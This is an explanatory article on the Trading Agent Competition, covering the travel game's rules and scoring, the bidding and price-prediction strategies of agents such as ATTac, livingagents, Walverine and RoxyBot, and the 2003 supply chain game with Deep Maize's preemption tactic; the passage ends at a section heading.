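# The Trading Agent Competition: its games, its findings and its research legacy

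## How the competition began and how its travel game worked

The Trading Agent Competition (TAC) is a series of research tournaments in which programs written by different teams trade against one another in a simulated market. These programs, called trading agents, decide by themselves what to bid, buy and sell. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan and his former doctoral student Peter Wurman, by then at North Carolina State University, organised the first tournament in 2000. In its game, each program played a travel agent buying flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets for a group of clients. Later games dealt with supply chains (2003), running markets (2007) and advertising auctions (2009).

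Automated trading was already well established in 2000, but researchers lacked good evidence about which strategies worked. *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues, 2002) explained why. People with successful trading programs kept their strategies secret to protect their advantage, and people whose programs had failed were no more willing to discuss them. Researchers therefore tested their own agents against opponents they had also written. This is a weak test because how well a strategy does depends on what the other traders do. An agent that always outbids its rivals, for example, looks good against timid bidders but goes broke against copies of itself. A researcher who writes every trader in an experiment therefore also chooses how hard the experiment will be.

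The solution was to have strangers write the opponents. The Santa Fe Double Auction Tournament of 1990 was a precedent, and Wellman, Cheng and colleagues (2003) named it as an inspiration in *Trading agents competing*. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, and matching offers trade, roughly as on a stock exchange. Economists had studied double auctions for years before the tournament, but they still learned a lot from it about how to bid in one. In *ICMAS-00 Trading Agents Competition Announcement*, Wurman (2000) also pointed to the success of contests in other parts of artificial intelligence and hoped for shared benchmarks. Kiekintveld and Reeves (2004) add in *Trading Agent Competition Demo* that when a third party sets the problem, researchers have less room to pick one that favors their method.

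The organisers ran the contest on the Michigan Internet AuctionBot, which their laboratory had operated since 1996. An early description in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's called it a free auction service for both people and programs. Its users could set up many kinds of auction, while ordinary sites offered only one or two. O'Malley (2001), in *Agents & Automated Online Trading*, described how the competition used it. Each entrant's program ran on the entrant's own machine, anywhere in the world, and connected over the internet to the server in Michigan. It logged in, sent bids as text messages and received prices in return. During the 2000 finals, requests took up to ten seconds on average and sometimes 20 to 30, and a single inefficient database query could delay a bid by about half a minute. These delays mattered because a game lasted only fifteen minutes and nearly all entrants wanted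 to bid at the very end.

### Boston, Tampa and the move to Sweden

Practice games began in February 2000 and numbered in the thousands. A qualifying round in June and early July left twelve semifinalists, and eight agents played the final on 8 July in Boston, at a workshop of the International Conference on Multiagent Systems. The University of Michigan's *Lab sponsors competition for e-commerce robots* (2000) listed hobby programmers and talented school pupils among the expected entrants, alongside academic laboratories, and said that beginners would be able to download simple "dummy" agents and improve them.

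The safest figure for the number of entrants is 18 teams, though sources differ. Wellman and his co-organisers gave 18 participants from six countries, and O'Malley, who worked on the Michigan team, gave 18 affiliations, which suggests that both were counting teams. Stone and Greenwald (2000), in *The First International Trading Agent Competition*, counted 22 agents, while Peter Stone, writing alone some time later, gave 16 agents from six countries. Teams with more than one agent probably explain the gap between 18 and 22, though the sources for those figures don't reconcile them. The Swedish group behind the finalist T1, for example, registered several agents, partly to find out whether the rules favoured collusion. The rules did favour it, because agents had unlimited credit, so one could get a very high score by selling overpriced event tickets to a partner that was losing money on purpose.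 The organisers then banned this.

The second tournament ended on 14 October 2001 in Tampa, Florida, at the ACM Conference on Electronic Commerce. In the qualifying round, 28 agents played about 270 games each, and 16 advanced to the semifinals. The teams played the semifinals and a 24-game final in a single day. Wellman and colleagues report that the two competition servers logged more than 25 million bids in the last six months of 2001, about a quarter of them after the tournament, as entrants kept running their own experiments.

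The Swedish Institute of Computer Science (SICS) took over for the third event, in Edmonton in July 2002. It wrote an open-source version of the server and kept the 2001 rules. It was still running the competition in 2004.

### The rules of the travel game

Eight agents play each game, and each has eight clients. All 64 clients want to fly from "TACtown" to the host city and back within the same five days and four nights. An agent knows what its own clients want but, as *RoxyBot-06* (2014) points out, not what the other 56 want, and they all need the same hotel rooms. Agents trade in 28 simultaneous auctions: eight for flights (inbound on days 1 to 4, outbound on days 2 to 5), eight for hotels (two hotels, four nights) and twelve for entertainment (three events, four nights). A game lasted fifteen minutes in 2000, twelve in 2001 and nine in a later version.

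Flights are the simplest. The organisers' program, the "TAC seller", has unlimited seats and posts a price for each flight, initially between $250 and $400. An agent can buy at the current price or wait for the next one, but it cannot resell a ticket.

Hotel rooms are scarce. There are two hotels, one good and one poor (in Boston the organisers called them the Grand Hotel and Le Fleabag Inn), and each has 16 rooms a night. That makes 128 room-nights for 64 clients, or two nights each, so everyone can have a trip but many have to settle for a short one. Each hotel's rooms for each night are sold in a rising auction, where the sixteen highest bids win and every winner pays the sixteenth-highest price. In an example Stone (2003) gives in *TAC*, there are 15 bids at $300, two at $150 and some lower ones. The $300 bids and the earlier $150 bid win, and all sixteen winners pay $150. Agents see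 only the current sixteenth-highest bid, which they have to beat to get in, and they can't withdraw a bid or resell a room. Under this pricing rule, a very high bid costs nothing extra unless too many others also bid very high.

Each agent starts with a few random entertainment tickets and trades them with the other agents in continuous double auctions, where a trade goes through as soon as one agent offers to buy at or above another's selling price. Agents can resell tickets, but not flights or rooms.

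Each of these markets is fairly simple on its own, but the value of one good depends on which others the client gets. A flight in, a flight out and a room for every night between are complements, meaning they are worth more together than apart. In this game the separate pieces are worth nothing, because a client with one night missing has no trip. Rooms in the two hotels for the same night are substitutes, meaning a client who has one gains nothing from the other. So are a baseball ticket and a symphony ticket for the same evening. No auction sells whole trips, so an agent has to bid on the parts, often committing money to one before it is clear whether it will get the rest.

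### Scoring a trip

A trip counts only if the client arrives before leaving, stays in one hotel throughout, attends at most one event a night and sees no event twice. Any other bundle of goods has a utility of zero. For a valid trip,

utility = 1000 − travel penalty + hotel bonus + fun bonus

The travel penalty is 100 for each day between the client's actual and ideal arrival dates, plus 100 for each day between the actual and ideal departure dates. The hotel bonus is the value the client places on the good hotel, between 50 and 150, and it applies only if the client stays there. The fun bonus is the sum of the values the client places on the events attended, each between 0 and 200.

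For example, a client wants to arrive on day 2 and leave on day 4, and values the good hotel at 100. The agent books a trip from day 2 to day 3 with a stay in the good hotel and a ticket the client values at 150. Leaving one day early incurs a penalty of 100, so the client's utility is 1000 − 100 + 100 + 150 = 1150.

An agent's score is the total utility of its clients minus its net spending. Suppose the flights cost $310 and $330, the room $140 and the ticket $80, which was about the usual ticket price in 2001. The agent spends $860, so this client adds 1150 − 860 = 290 to its score. Sending the client home early scores better here than the full stay, which would raise the utility to 1250 but require a second night. If that night also cost $140 and the flight home cost the same, the agent would spend $1000 and the client would add only 250. Cutting a night that costs more than $100 raises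 the score, unless the client could have used the extra evening for another good ticket.

ATTac, the agent that finished first in 2000, arranged a similar trip in a game that Stone and Greenwald recorded. One of its clients wanted to travel on days 2 to 4 but travelled on days 2 to 3. The client stayed in the good hotel, which it valued at 86, and got a baseball ticket worth 197, for a utility of 1183. The utilities of ATTac's eight clients totalled 9443. ATTac spent $5364 and earned $75 from selling tickets, so its score was 9443 − 5364 + 75 = 4154.

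In 2000 the agents also had four minutes after each game to decide which client got which goods. This was easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose client A values the symphony at $90 and the theatre at $80, client B values them at $175 and $150, and the agent holds one ticket to each for the same night. Serving A first gives A the symphony and B the theatre, worth $240 in all, while giving A the theatre and B the symphony is worth $255. But every finalist got at least 96% of the possible utility over its games, and two of the eight found the best allocation every time. The organisers considered the problem solved, and from 2001 the server worked out the best allocation for each agent.

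### What the organisers changed for 2001

Random flight prices turned out to be a flaw in the 2000 game. According to the University of Michigan, Wellman had called the flight market "very realistic" before the first tournament because prices changed "pretty much at random". Every 30 to 40 seconds, a flight's price moved by a random amount between −$10 and +$10, within limits of $150 and $600. The average change was zero, so except near the limits an agent lost nothing by waiting. Waiting also let it learn more about which hotel rooms it was likely to get, so it could avoid wasting money on flights for clients without rooms. Agents therefore bought their flights between five minutes and 30 seconds before the close. The slow server was almost the only reason not to wait even longer. A cautious agent timed its own bidding cycles, averaged the three longest, and allowed twice that time before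 the close.

Greenwald and Stone (2001), in *Autonomous Bidding Agents in the Trading Agent Competition*, suggested that flights should get dearer or run out. The organisers chose the first. From 2001 each price change was a random draw between −10 and x(t), where

x(t) = 10 + (xₐ − 10) × t/720

Here t is the number of seconds since the start, 720 is the length of the game in seconds, and xₐ is a number between 10 and 90 that the server picks at random for each flight and does not reveal. The organisers also raised the price ceiling to $800. If xₐ is 70, then halfway through the game, at t = 360, x(t) = 10 + 60 × 0.5 = 40, so the next change lies anywhere between −$10 and +$40 and averages +$15. The average change starts at zero and grows as the game goes on. With a change every 35 seconds, an agent that waits four minutes to buy this flight can expect to pay about $35 more, and one that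 waits eleven minutes about $260 more. (Stone gives the interval between changes as 24 to 32 seconds, which would make waiting even more expensive.) The price of a flight with xₐ close to 10 hardly drifts, but the agent has to guess xₐ from the prices it sees.

Designers handled the new trade-off in different ways. In the 2001 final, the eventual winner, livingagents, bought all its flights about a minute into the game, while an agent from Stanford took more than four minutes on average.

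The entertainment tickets needed a smaller change. In 2000 each agent got zero, one or two tickets, most often one, for every event on every night. These averaged twelve per agent and were spread so evenly that an agent could do reasonably well by keeping what it had. In 2001 every agent got exactly twelve, concentrated on two nights. It got four tickets to one event and two to another on either the first or the last night, and the same again on one of the middle nights. Few agents could use four tickets to one event on one night, so most had a reason to sell.

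The hotel auctions were the hardest to fix. The organisers had expected agents to hold back their bids, and in 2000 they tried to prevent this by letting a hotel auction close early after a random period of inactivity. Agents kept the auctions open by submitting tiny raises at regular intervals. Prices rose slowly for most of the game and then jumped in the last moments, when agents placed their real bids. In practice these were sealed-bid auctions, because agents could learn nothing from the prices until it was too late to use it.

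The agents' designers had good reason to bid late. Greenwald and Stone compared the game with eBay, whose auctions also end at a fixed time, and cited the economists Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels, who had argued that bidding there at the last possible moment can be an equilibrium strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. If all the others are waiting, an agent that bids early reveals its intentions and gets little in return. Urging entrants to bid sooner would therefore have been useless, and the rules had to change. Greenwald and Stone suggested the method Amazon used at the time, which extended an auction by ten minutes after every new winning bid, but they saw that such an auction might never end.

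From 2001, the organisers closed the hotel auctions in random order, one a minute, the first after four minutes and the last after eleven. Any open auction might be the next to close, so an agent needed a serious bid in every one it cared about. Wellman and colleagues admitted that real markets seldom close auctions this way. Agents still bid late, now in the last seconds of each minute, but every minute one price became final and the others moved, and agents could change their plans for the remaining rooms.

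## What the travel game taught about bidding, 2000 to 2007

Until the game ends, an agent in the travel game must keep deciding whether to bid on a good now or later, how many units to buy or sell, and what price to offer. It can't make these decisions for each good separately, because the value of a flight depends on the hotel rooms that go with it. In their account of the 2001 tournament, Wellman and colleagues therefore single out the completion problem, which is to decide what the agent should still buy or sell, given what it already holds and the prices it expects.

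The answer is a shopping list, but the agent also needs to know how much to offer for each item. Most agents started from the item's marginal utility, which is the value of the best plan with the item minus that of the best plan without it. Suppose a client values the good hotel 100 more than the poor one, where a room is available for $60. A room in the good hotel raises the client's utility by 100 and saves the agent $60, so its marginal utility is $160. The calculation requires solving the completion problem twice, and the result depends heavily on whether the agent has an alternative.

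### Why hotel prices soared in 2000

In 2000 the agents often had no alternative. They bought their flights near the end of the game and placed their real hotel bids at about the same time. Suppose a client's one-night trip is worth 1100 and the agent has already spent $650 on the flights. If only one hotel still has affordable rooms, the trip is worth 1100 with a room there and nothing without one, so the room's marginal utility is the full 1100. The cost of the flights doesn't reduce it, because the agent has spent that money either way.

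A bid of $1100 looks reckless but makes sense for a single agent. If the room costs $100, the client adds 1100 − 650 − 100 = 350 to the score. If it costs the full $1100, the client subtracts 650, which is exactly what the agent would lose by not getting the room. Stone and Greenwald make this argument for one-night trips. (It is not quite exact, because an agent that happens to place the sixteenth-highest bid sets the price it pays.)

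Longer trips are riskier. If the same client needs two nights, each room is worth 1100 if the agent gets the other, so the agent bids $1100 for each. If both rooms then cost $800, the agent pays $1600 to complete a trip worth 1100, and the client's trip lowers its score by 1150. Giving up would have lowered it by only 650. Bidding $550 for each room would remove this risk, but losing either room would still ruin the trip.

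In the preliminary rounds, only a few agents bid their full marginal utility for rooms. They generally beat the others, because they always got their rooms and paid far less than the roughly $1000 they had offered. Most teams copied them for the competition itself. Once 16 such bids arrived for the same room type, the sixteenth-highest bid was around $1000, and every winner paid that price. Greenwald and Stone report many negative scores.

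### How ATTac-2000 avoided the expensive rooms

The winner, ATTac-2000, bid just as high as the others but chose trips that avoided the hotel rooms whose prices were most likely to soar. Stone, Littman and colleagues (2011), who wrote the agent at AT&T Labs, describe it in *ATTac-2000*. At every opportunity, it computed the most profitable set of trips for its eight clients, usually in under a second. In this calculation, it used a hotel's predicted closing price whenever that was higher than the current price. It started with a guess for each hotel, treating nights 1 and 4 as alike and nights 2 and 3 as alike, and corrected the guesses as tournament games finished. The most contested rooms were those in the good hotel on the two middle nights.

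The team also prepared for games in which prices stayed low. With two high bidders, a price could soar only if all 16 of their clients needed the same hotel on the same night, which was very unlikely. ATTac-2000 therefore downloaded the list of participants from the competition's web page, looked them up in a database of past bidding, and used its predictions only if it found at least three high bidders. Some people at the competition questioned whether this was ethical. The check made little difference, because every game of the final had several high bidders.

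Better timing may have mattered as much. In the preliminary rounds ATTac-2000 started its final purchases 50 seconds before the close, which was sometimes too late for the slow server. It scored below zero in seven of 88 games. Its designers then made it time its own bidding cycle and start two cycles before the close, and after that it always got its bids in. Over the 13 games of the semifinals and final it averaged 3398, against 3283 for RoxyBot from Brown University. The standard deviation of its scores fell from 1600 in the preliminaries to 443. With so few games, a lead of 115 points could easily be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for its lead over the bottom four finalists, which averaged between 1167 and 2198.

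Stone and colleagues then ran a larger experiment against two altered versions of their agent. Both planned from current hotel prices instead of predicted ones. The "high bidder" still offered full marginal utility, while the "low bidder" offered only $50 more than the current price.

| High bidders among the seven rivals | Games | ATTac-2000's average lead over each high bidder | Its average lead over each low bidder |
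|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 9526 | none present |
| 6 | 87 | 10,679 | 1389 |
| 5 | 84 | 10,310 | 2650 |
| 4 | 48 | 10,005 | 4015 |
| 3 | 21 | 5067 | 3639 |
| 2 | 282 | 209 (not significant) | 2710 |

The enormous leads came mostly from the high bidders' losses on overpriced rooms. ATTac-2000's average score also tended to fall as the number of high bidders rose. The experiment is good evidence that price prediction helped when prices soared and did no harm otherwise. It is weaker evidence about the agent as a whole, because the same team wrote all the opponents, and the competition was meant to replace that kind of test. The designers acknowledged that they had not solved the case of eight copies of ATTac-2000 playing each other, which would all move to the same supposedly cheap rooms and get large negative scores. RoxyBot and the third-placed agent, Aster, reduced this risk by limiting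 how many rooms of one type they went after, though this put them at some disadvantage when prices stayed low.

### The 2001 final

In the next year's final, played under the new rules for flights and hotels, the top two agents had nearly opposite designs. Living Systems AG's livingagents made a plan at the start and kept to it. It took the opening flight prices, assumed that hotel prices would match their averages from the preliminary rounds, and worked out the best trips. Then it bought all the flights, bid high enough on the rooms to be nearly certain of getting them, and never checked the flight or hotel auctions again. For entertainment, it assumed a price of $80 and watched only for good offers. Researchers call such a strategy open-loop, while a closed-loop agent keeps revising its plan as prices change.

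ATTac, rewritten for 2001, was closed-loop. It learned a probability distribution for each hotel's closing price using boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak prediction rules into a stronger one. It sampled prices from these distributions, computed each room's value under each sample, and bid the average. It updated the distributions and its bids as prices moved. It bought a flight only when the expected cost of waiting exceeded the benefit of learning more. It also sometimes bought spare rooms in case the ones it preferred became too expensive.

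The final lasted 24 games. After eight, livingagents led the second-placed agent, SouthamptonTAC, by more than 135 points a game, and after sixteen it led ATTac and Cornell's whitebear by more than 250. ATTac then narrowed the gap to 22 points a game with one game left, which it needed to win by 514 points. ATTac scored a strong 3979 in that game, but livingagents scored 4626. The final averages were 3670 for livingagents, 3622 for ATTac and 3513 for whitebear. SouthamptonTAC finished sixth, but would have been third without a crash in one game.

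livingagents could win without watching the hotel auctions because its rivals watched them. When a room became expensive, the closed-loop agents moved to other rooms, which kept its price from rising further. livingagents benefited from the lower and steadier prices but avoided the costs of staying flexible, since it didn't wait while flights became more expensive and bought no spare rooms. Hotel prices in the final were well below the averages it had planned on.

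Eight copies of livingagents would have had no such help. All of them would have bid very high on rooms chosen in advance, none would have backed off, and most trips would have lost money. Wellman and colleagues based this prediction on earlier experiments with ATTac-2000, where similar behaviour had that effect. They expected some balance between the two kinds of agent. If hotel prices vary a lot, an agent does better by watching them and buying whatever turns out cheap. If they vary little, a closed-loop agent can lose more by waiting and hedging than it gains from the information.

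Luck with clients could also have decided a contest this close. Wellman and colleagues used the seeding round to estimate how scores depended on three features of an agent's clients: how many days they wanted to travel, how much they valued entertainment, and how much of their preferred travel fell on the less crowded days. They then used these estimates to adjust the scores in the final, which took 66 points from livingagents, gave 42 to ATTac, and put ATTac ahead, 3664 to 3604. They had tried a few sets of features before choosing these, so the adjusted order isn't certain either. The two agents were probably about equally good against that field.

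The 2002 tournament gives some further evidence that the simple plan's success the year before was not just luck. Both agents entered essentially unchanged. According to Wellman and colleagues, livingagents missed two games of the final because of a bug, but averaged 3393 in the others, only 20 points behind the winner's average. ATTac came first in the seeding round but went out in the semifinals, possibly because of technical trouble after a move to different computers.

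### Which agents predicted prices best?

Both kinds of agent needed to forecast hotel prices at the start of the game, before any useful hotel bids had appeared. In *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2011) asked the 2002 entrants how they did this. Sixteen of the 19 teams replied, and 13 had used explicit predictions in the tournament. The study compared these predictions with the actual prices in the 60 games of the semifinals and final.

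Ten of the 13 agents relied on past prices. One averaged prices over the previous 200 games, and another over the previous ten. SouthamptonTAC classified games as competitive, semi-competitive or non-competitive, and had a list of typical prices for each type. Two agents used machine learning. ATTac used its boosting method, and Oracle India's kavayaH used a neural network for each hotel and night.

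Michigan's own agent, Walverine, used no past prices at all. Instead it calculated a competitive equilibrium, the set of prices at which demand for every room type equals the supply of 16. It knew its own eight clients' preferences and estimated the demand of the other 56 from the probabilities in the rules. From a starting guess, it repeatedly adjusted each price:

new price = old price + α × (rooms demanded − 16)

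The number α controls the size of each price change. If α is 0.5, the price rises by $4 when the clients would want 24 rooms at the old price, and falls by $3 when they would want only ten. Exact equilibrium prices may not exist in this game, but 300 rounds of adjustment usually produced prices close enough to equilibrium.

The study scored predictions by the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the eight predicted prices and the eight actual ones, and by the "expected value of perfect prediction", which measures how much value an agent loses by relying on an inaccurate forecast. Suppose an agent uses its predicted prices to pick a trip that turns out to be worth $300 more than it costs. With the true prices, it would have picked one worth $340 more than its cost, so the loss on this client is $40. The measure is the average loss over all the clients the game might generate, and a perfect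 forecast scores zero.

Walverine and the 2001 version of ATTac's predictor did best, with no significant difference between them. On the second measure they were the only ones to beat the best fixed forecast that the researchers could find with hindsight. Walverine's average loss was $38.0 a client. (The version of ATTac's predictor trained on 2002 data did much worse, probably because of a bug.)

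The three best predictors, counting kavayaH, were the only three that used flight prices. Cheap flights on a given day draw more clients to that day, which raises the price of the rooms they need. When the researchers made Walverine ignore the opening flight prices, its loss rose to $47.9, while ignoring its own clients' preferences raised it only to $38.6. An agent could learn the effect of flight prices from hundreds of games or derive it from economic theory, and predict about as accurately either way.

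Better forecasts did not decide the tournament, though. The top two agents in the 2002 final, whitebear and SouthamptonTAC, both started from historical prices, while Walverine came fifth and kavayaH seventh. Across the tournament games, accuracy explained at most 12% of the variation in scores. In separate trials where Walverine played copies of itself, cutting the loss by a dollar per client raised its score by about 9 to 12 points, somewhat more than the eight points expected with eight clients. Accuracy therefore helps when all else is equal, but the tournament agents differed greatly in other ways. The study also covered only opening forecasts, and several agents put more work into updating their forecasts during the game. Its second measure suits agents that choose trips early, and the study acknowledges that the measure was chosen with Walverine's way of using forecasts in mind.

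### RoxyBot-06 and bidding on sampled prices

A forecast can also include how uncertain a price is. Suppose a room that would add $180 to the value of an agent's plan is equally likely to cost $20 or $380. The average is $200, so an agent that plans with averages won't bid on it. But a bid of $180 gains $160 half the time and loses nothing otherwise. Agents should therefore do better using the whole distribution, but for years tests didn't show this. Tests with ATTac found no overall advantage in using distributions, and in tests with RoxyBot and Walverine, bids based on average prices did better.

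A likely reason is that those agents worked out a bid for each good separately, as if they would know all the other prices before making their next decisions. Rooms in two hotels for the same night may each be worth $150 to a client who has neither. An agent that bids $150 on both can win both, and one is then useless. Amy Greenwald's team at Brown, which had entered RoxyBot every year since 2000, eventually found a better way to use the distributions. *RoxyBot-06* describes the method, called sample average approximation. The agent generates a set of scenarios, each a complete list of future prices, and searches for the set of bids that gives the best average result across them. Winning two rooms where one would do lowers the result in every scenario where it happens, so the search takes it into account.

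RoxyBot-06 generated each scenario's hotel prices by drawing 56 random clients to represent its rivals' clients, then simulating auctions in which prices rose until demand no longer exceeded supply. This simplified Walverine's equilibrium idea, because prices could only rise. Each new draw gave different prices.

The method never bids more than the highest price in its scenarios, so it can miss hotel rooms that end up costing more. If the forecasts are right and there are 49 scenarios, the true price of a given room will be higher than all of them one time in 50. With eight independent hotel auctions, the chance that this happens in at least one is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. The team therefore added scenarios that each had one price set to its maximum.

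Controlled experiments supported the approach. The team compared two versions of it with six ways of bidding marginal utility, giving every agent the same price predictor so that only the bidding differed. Across 1000 games in which the agents' own bids set the prices, the two versions ranked highest. These games were much simpler than the real one because the agents already had their flights, there was no entertainment trading, and all hotels closed after one round of bids.

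The 2006 final was far closer. It ran for 165 games over three days, with the last day's games counting one and a half times. RoxyBot-06 came third on the first day, when it was mistakenly using a fixed forecast for entertainment prices. The team corrected this and also let the agent bid on flights twice a minute instead of once. RoxyBot-06 and Walverine both finished with about 4032 points, and RoxyBot-06 won by 0.22. On the last day, Walverine spent less on hotels and wasted fewer rooms, but RoxyBot-06 paid less for flights and did better on entertainment and hotel bonuses. The margin was too small to show which agent was better, so the case for the bidding method rests mainly on the controlled experiments.

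### Did the market get better?

Rankings compare agents only with one another. To judge the market as a whole, Wellman and colleagues measured the agents' combined result as a percentage of the best a central planner could have achieved for all 64 clients, knowing every preference and buying flights at their opening prices. The result was client utility minus the cost of flights. They left out payments for hotels and entertainment because these only transferred money from one party to another.

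In 2002 the market reached 67.0% in the qualifying round, 75.7% in the seeding round, 87.7% in the semifinals and 89.1% in the final. A plain equal split would have scored higher, at 95.2%. In that split, each agent gets two rooms in each hotel for each night and one ticket to each event, and assigns them to its clients as well as it can. This works well because the agents' clients are alike on average, so trading rooms gains little. It also removes the uncertainty. In the market, agents planned longer trips than the supply of rooms allowed, wasted flights, and bought rooms they didn't use.

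The best evidence of progress between years is the lower figure for the 2001 final, 85.7%. The organisers also entered ATTac-2000 in the 2001 seeding round, with one line changed so that it would bid before the first hotel closed. It averaged 2412, and twelve of the newer agents beat it. The comparison is harsh, because its designers had built it for the old rules. Entertainment trading did not become more efficient, scoring 85.5% in the 2001 final and 85.3% in 2002, probably because teams had concentrated on flights and hotels.

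Efficiency is an awkward measure of skill because an agent can raise its own score while making the market less efficient. Walverine normally shaded its hotel bids, offering less than a room was worth to it. When all eight agents were copies of Walverine that shaded, they averaged 3339 points and the market was 88.5% efficient. When none of them shaded, efficiency rose to 89.4% but their average fell to 3155, because more of the money went to the hotels. Shading was hard to sustain, though, because an agent whose rivals mostly shade does better by bidding its full value and winning the rooms they miss. By simulating every mix of the two strategies, the researchers found an equilibrium in which agents shade only 11% of the time and average 3209 points, less than when they all shade.

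Agents did not improve steadily in the later years. *RoxyBot-06* compared hotel prices in each final from 2002 to 2006 with calculated equilibrium prices. The match was poor in 2003, when many teams turned to the new supply chain game. It improved in 2004 and 2005, then worsened in 2006, when fewer agents took part. The 2006 winner scored about 600 points more than the 2002 winner, but by then the game had changed to let flight prices drift down as well as up.

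### The book *Autonomous Bidding Agents*

*Autonomous Bidding Agents* (Wellman, Greenwald and Stone, MIT Press, 2007) draws on seven years of this work. The first two of its nine chapters introduce the subject and explain the rules of the travel game. The next three cover bidding in interdependent markets, price prediction, and bidding with price predictions. The last four cover machine learning, strategies for particular kinds of market, experimental methods, and conclusions.

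Wellman, Greenwald and Stone had helped run the competition and had also entered it, with Walverine, RoxyBot and ATTac between them. Their *Book Announcement* (2008) presents this double role as an advantage, since they had worked on the problems and had also watched everyone else's solutions develop. However, it also meant that they had a stake in some of the ideas they were judging.

The book tries to draw general lessons about trading from one artificial game. It sets out a generic agent architecture meant to cover the designs seen in the competition, and restates the agents' problems in abstract form so that the solutions don't depend on details such as the number of hotels. It argues that abstract models alone leave out practical difficulties, while work on a single game can produce tricks that are useless elsewhere. It claims that going back and forth between the two made it possible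 to adapt the techniques to similar markets and even transfer them to quite different ones.

One of the three had earlier reached a less encouraging conclusion. Greenwald (2003) summarised 16 strategies in *The 2002 Trading Agent Competition* and found that they used a wide range of general AI techniques, including planning and machine learning, but that the most successful agents relied mainly on heuristics, or rules of thumb, designed for this game. The two findings are compatible if the general methods needed more time to mature, and RoxyBot-06's victory with a standard optimisation technique fits that explanation. But RoxyBot-06 won at the same travel game, and its designers wrote that they had not yet tested their approach in other applications.

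## The supply chain game and the rush to buy early

In 2003, a game about making and selling computers drew many teams away from the travel market. Norman Sadeh of Carnegie Mellon University conceived it in 2002 and wrote the rules with Raghu Arunachalam, Joakim Eriksson, Niclas Finne and Sverker Janson, in a collaboration between his university and the Swedish Institute of Computer Science. Collins, Ketter and Sadeh (2010) explain the idea behind the game in *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents*. A supply chain consists of separate companies, each seeking its own profit, so nobody can optimise it from the centre. Each company has to buy parts, run its factory and sell its products at the same time, without knowing what its rivals are doing.

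### The rules of the supply chain game

Six agents each run a computer maker for a simulated year of 220 days. Each day lasts 15 seconds, so a game takes 55 minutes. The agents have identical factories with limited capacity. They start with no stock and no money, so they have to borrow to buy their first parts.

Every PC needs a processor (CPU), a motherboard, memory and a hard disk. There are ten types of component, which combine into 16 models of PC. To buy components, an agent sends one of eight suppliers a request for a quote, stating a quantity and a delivery date. It can send each supplier up to ten requests a day. The supplier replies with an offer, which the agent accepts or declines. Customers send requests for PCs, each with a quantity, a due date, a penalty for late delivery and a maximum price. The lowest bid within that maximum wins the order. An agent's score is its total profit,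 and any components or PCs left at the end are worth nothing.

Demand is hard to predict. It starts at a random level between 80 and 320 customer requests a day, each for one to 20 PCs. It then follows a trend that itself changes at random, so high demand can disappear within weeks.

### Why agents bought everything on the first day

In the 2003 rules, a supplier could make about 500 units of a component a day and set its price by a fixed formula:

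price = base price × (1 − 0.5 × free capacity / total capacity)

Both capacities cover the period from the present to the delivery date. For delivery in 30 days, the total capacity is 500 × 30 = 15,000 units. If nobody has ordered anything, all of it is free and the component costs half its base price. If agents have already ordered 6,000 units, 60% is free and the price is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the base price.

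On day 0, the first day of the game, suppliers have all their capacity available and every component costs half its base price, the lowest it ever gets. If the parts of a PC have base prices totalling $2000, an agent can order them that day for $1000, while customers' maximum prices for that PC range from $1500 to $2500. Storage was free in 2003, so agents seemed to have every reason to order a year's supply at once.

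Buying early causes problems when all six agents do it. Customer demand is still unknown on day 0. If it turns out to be low, the agents are stuck with parts that will be worthless at the end of the year, and they undercut one another until PCs sell for less than their parts cost. Huge orders also arrive unevenly, so an agent may have plenty of memory but no disks for months. An agent that holds back suffers too, because its rivals' orders use up the suppliers' capacity and raise the price of whatever it buys later.

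In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues traced how the practice spread. TacTex, from the University of Texas, asked every supplier for 8000 of each component in its first qualifying game and finished that round in first place. Others followed with larger orders. Nobody mentioned the tactic on the competition's message boards, perhaps because it was too valuable to share. By the second seeding round, every agent ranked above the University of Michigan's Deep Maize was buying aggressively on day 0.

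The rush to buy early was especially bad for Deep Maize. As Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues describe in *Distributed Feedback Control for Decision Making on Supply Chains*, the agent updated its demand forecast every day and bought or sold to keep its stock near a target. Those forecasts were of little use when it had to buy nearly everything before it had any data to forecast from.

### The request for 85,000 units

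Deep Maize's designers decided to block the other agents' first-day orders, a tactic they called preemption. On day 0 the agent asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component, to be delivered by day 30. That is 170 days' worth of capacity, so no supplier could deliver it in time. Under the rules, the supplier instead offered a choice between whatever it could make by day 30 and the full quantity around day 172. It reserved the capacity for both offers until Deep Maize replied the next day, so any request it considered after this one got a useless offer.

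Deep Maize then accepted the partial delivery, at most 14,000 cheap units, and turned down the rest. Suppliers handled agents in random order, so some rivals still got their orders in first. The game's designers had foreseen this kind of trick and made suppliers give lower priority to agents that turned down offers. The Michigan team judged that priority on later days would matter less, since most rivals were concentrating on day 0.

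The team saved the tactic for the second semifinals, in Acapulco in August 2003, and had never tried it against other teams' agents. Soon after the middle of the first game, someone asked in the competition's chatroom, "why we can't get hard disks?" The table gives the average profit per agent and the average number of units the agents ordered in total from each supplier of each component in response to day-0 requests.

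| Round | Deep Maize | Units ordered | Average profit per agent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First semifinals, heat 1 | absent | 59,390 | 2.97 |
| First semifinals, heat 2 | played without preemption | 46,989 | −3.05 |
| Second semifinals, heat 1 | preempted | 27,377 | 7.02 |
| Second semifinals, heat 2 | absent | 70,744 | −17.51 |
| Final | preempted | 27,172 | 4.05 |

(Network trouble stopped Deep Maize from preempting in one game of its second semifinal and two games of the final. The table leaves out another semifinal game, in which a rival with a bad connection lost $364 million.)

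RedAgent, from McGill University, won the final with an average profit of $11.61 million, ahead of Deep Maize with $9.47 million. RedAgent had not relied heavily on day-0 orders and kept buying parts throughout the game, so preemption did it little harm.

The gap of more than $24 million between the two heats of the second semifinals may partly reflect the different agents in them, since the heat with preemption included RedAgent. Deep Maize's presence alone can't explain the gap, because in the first semifinals the heat without it was more profitable. Across all the semifinal and final games, the average was a profit of $3.97 million with preemption and a loss of $4.02 million without it, a difference that was only marginally significant. Demand also varied from game to game. Preemption appeared to help when demand was low but to hurt in the games with the highest demand, when large early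 orders would have been profitable.

### Testing preemption with empirical game-theoretic analysis

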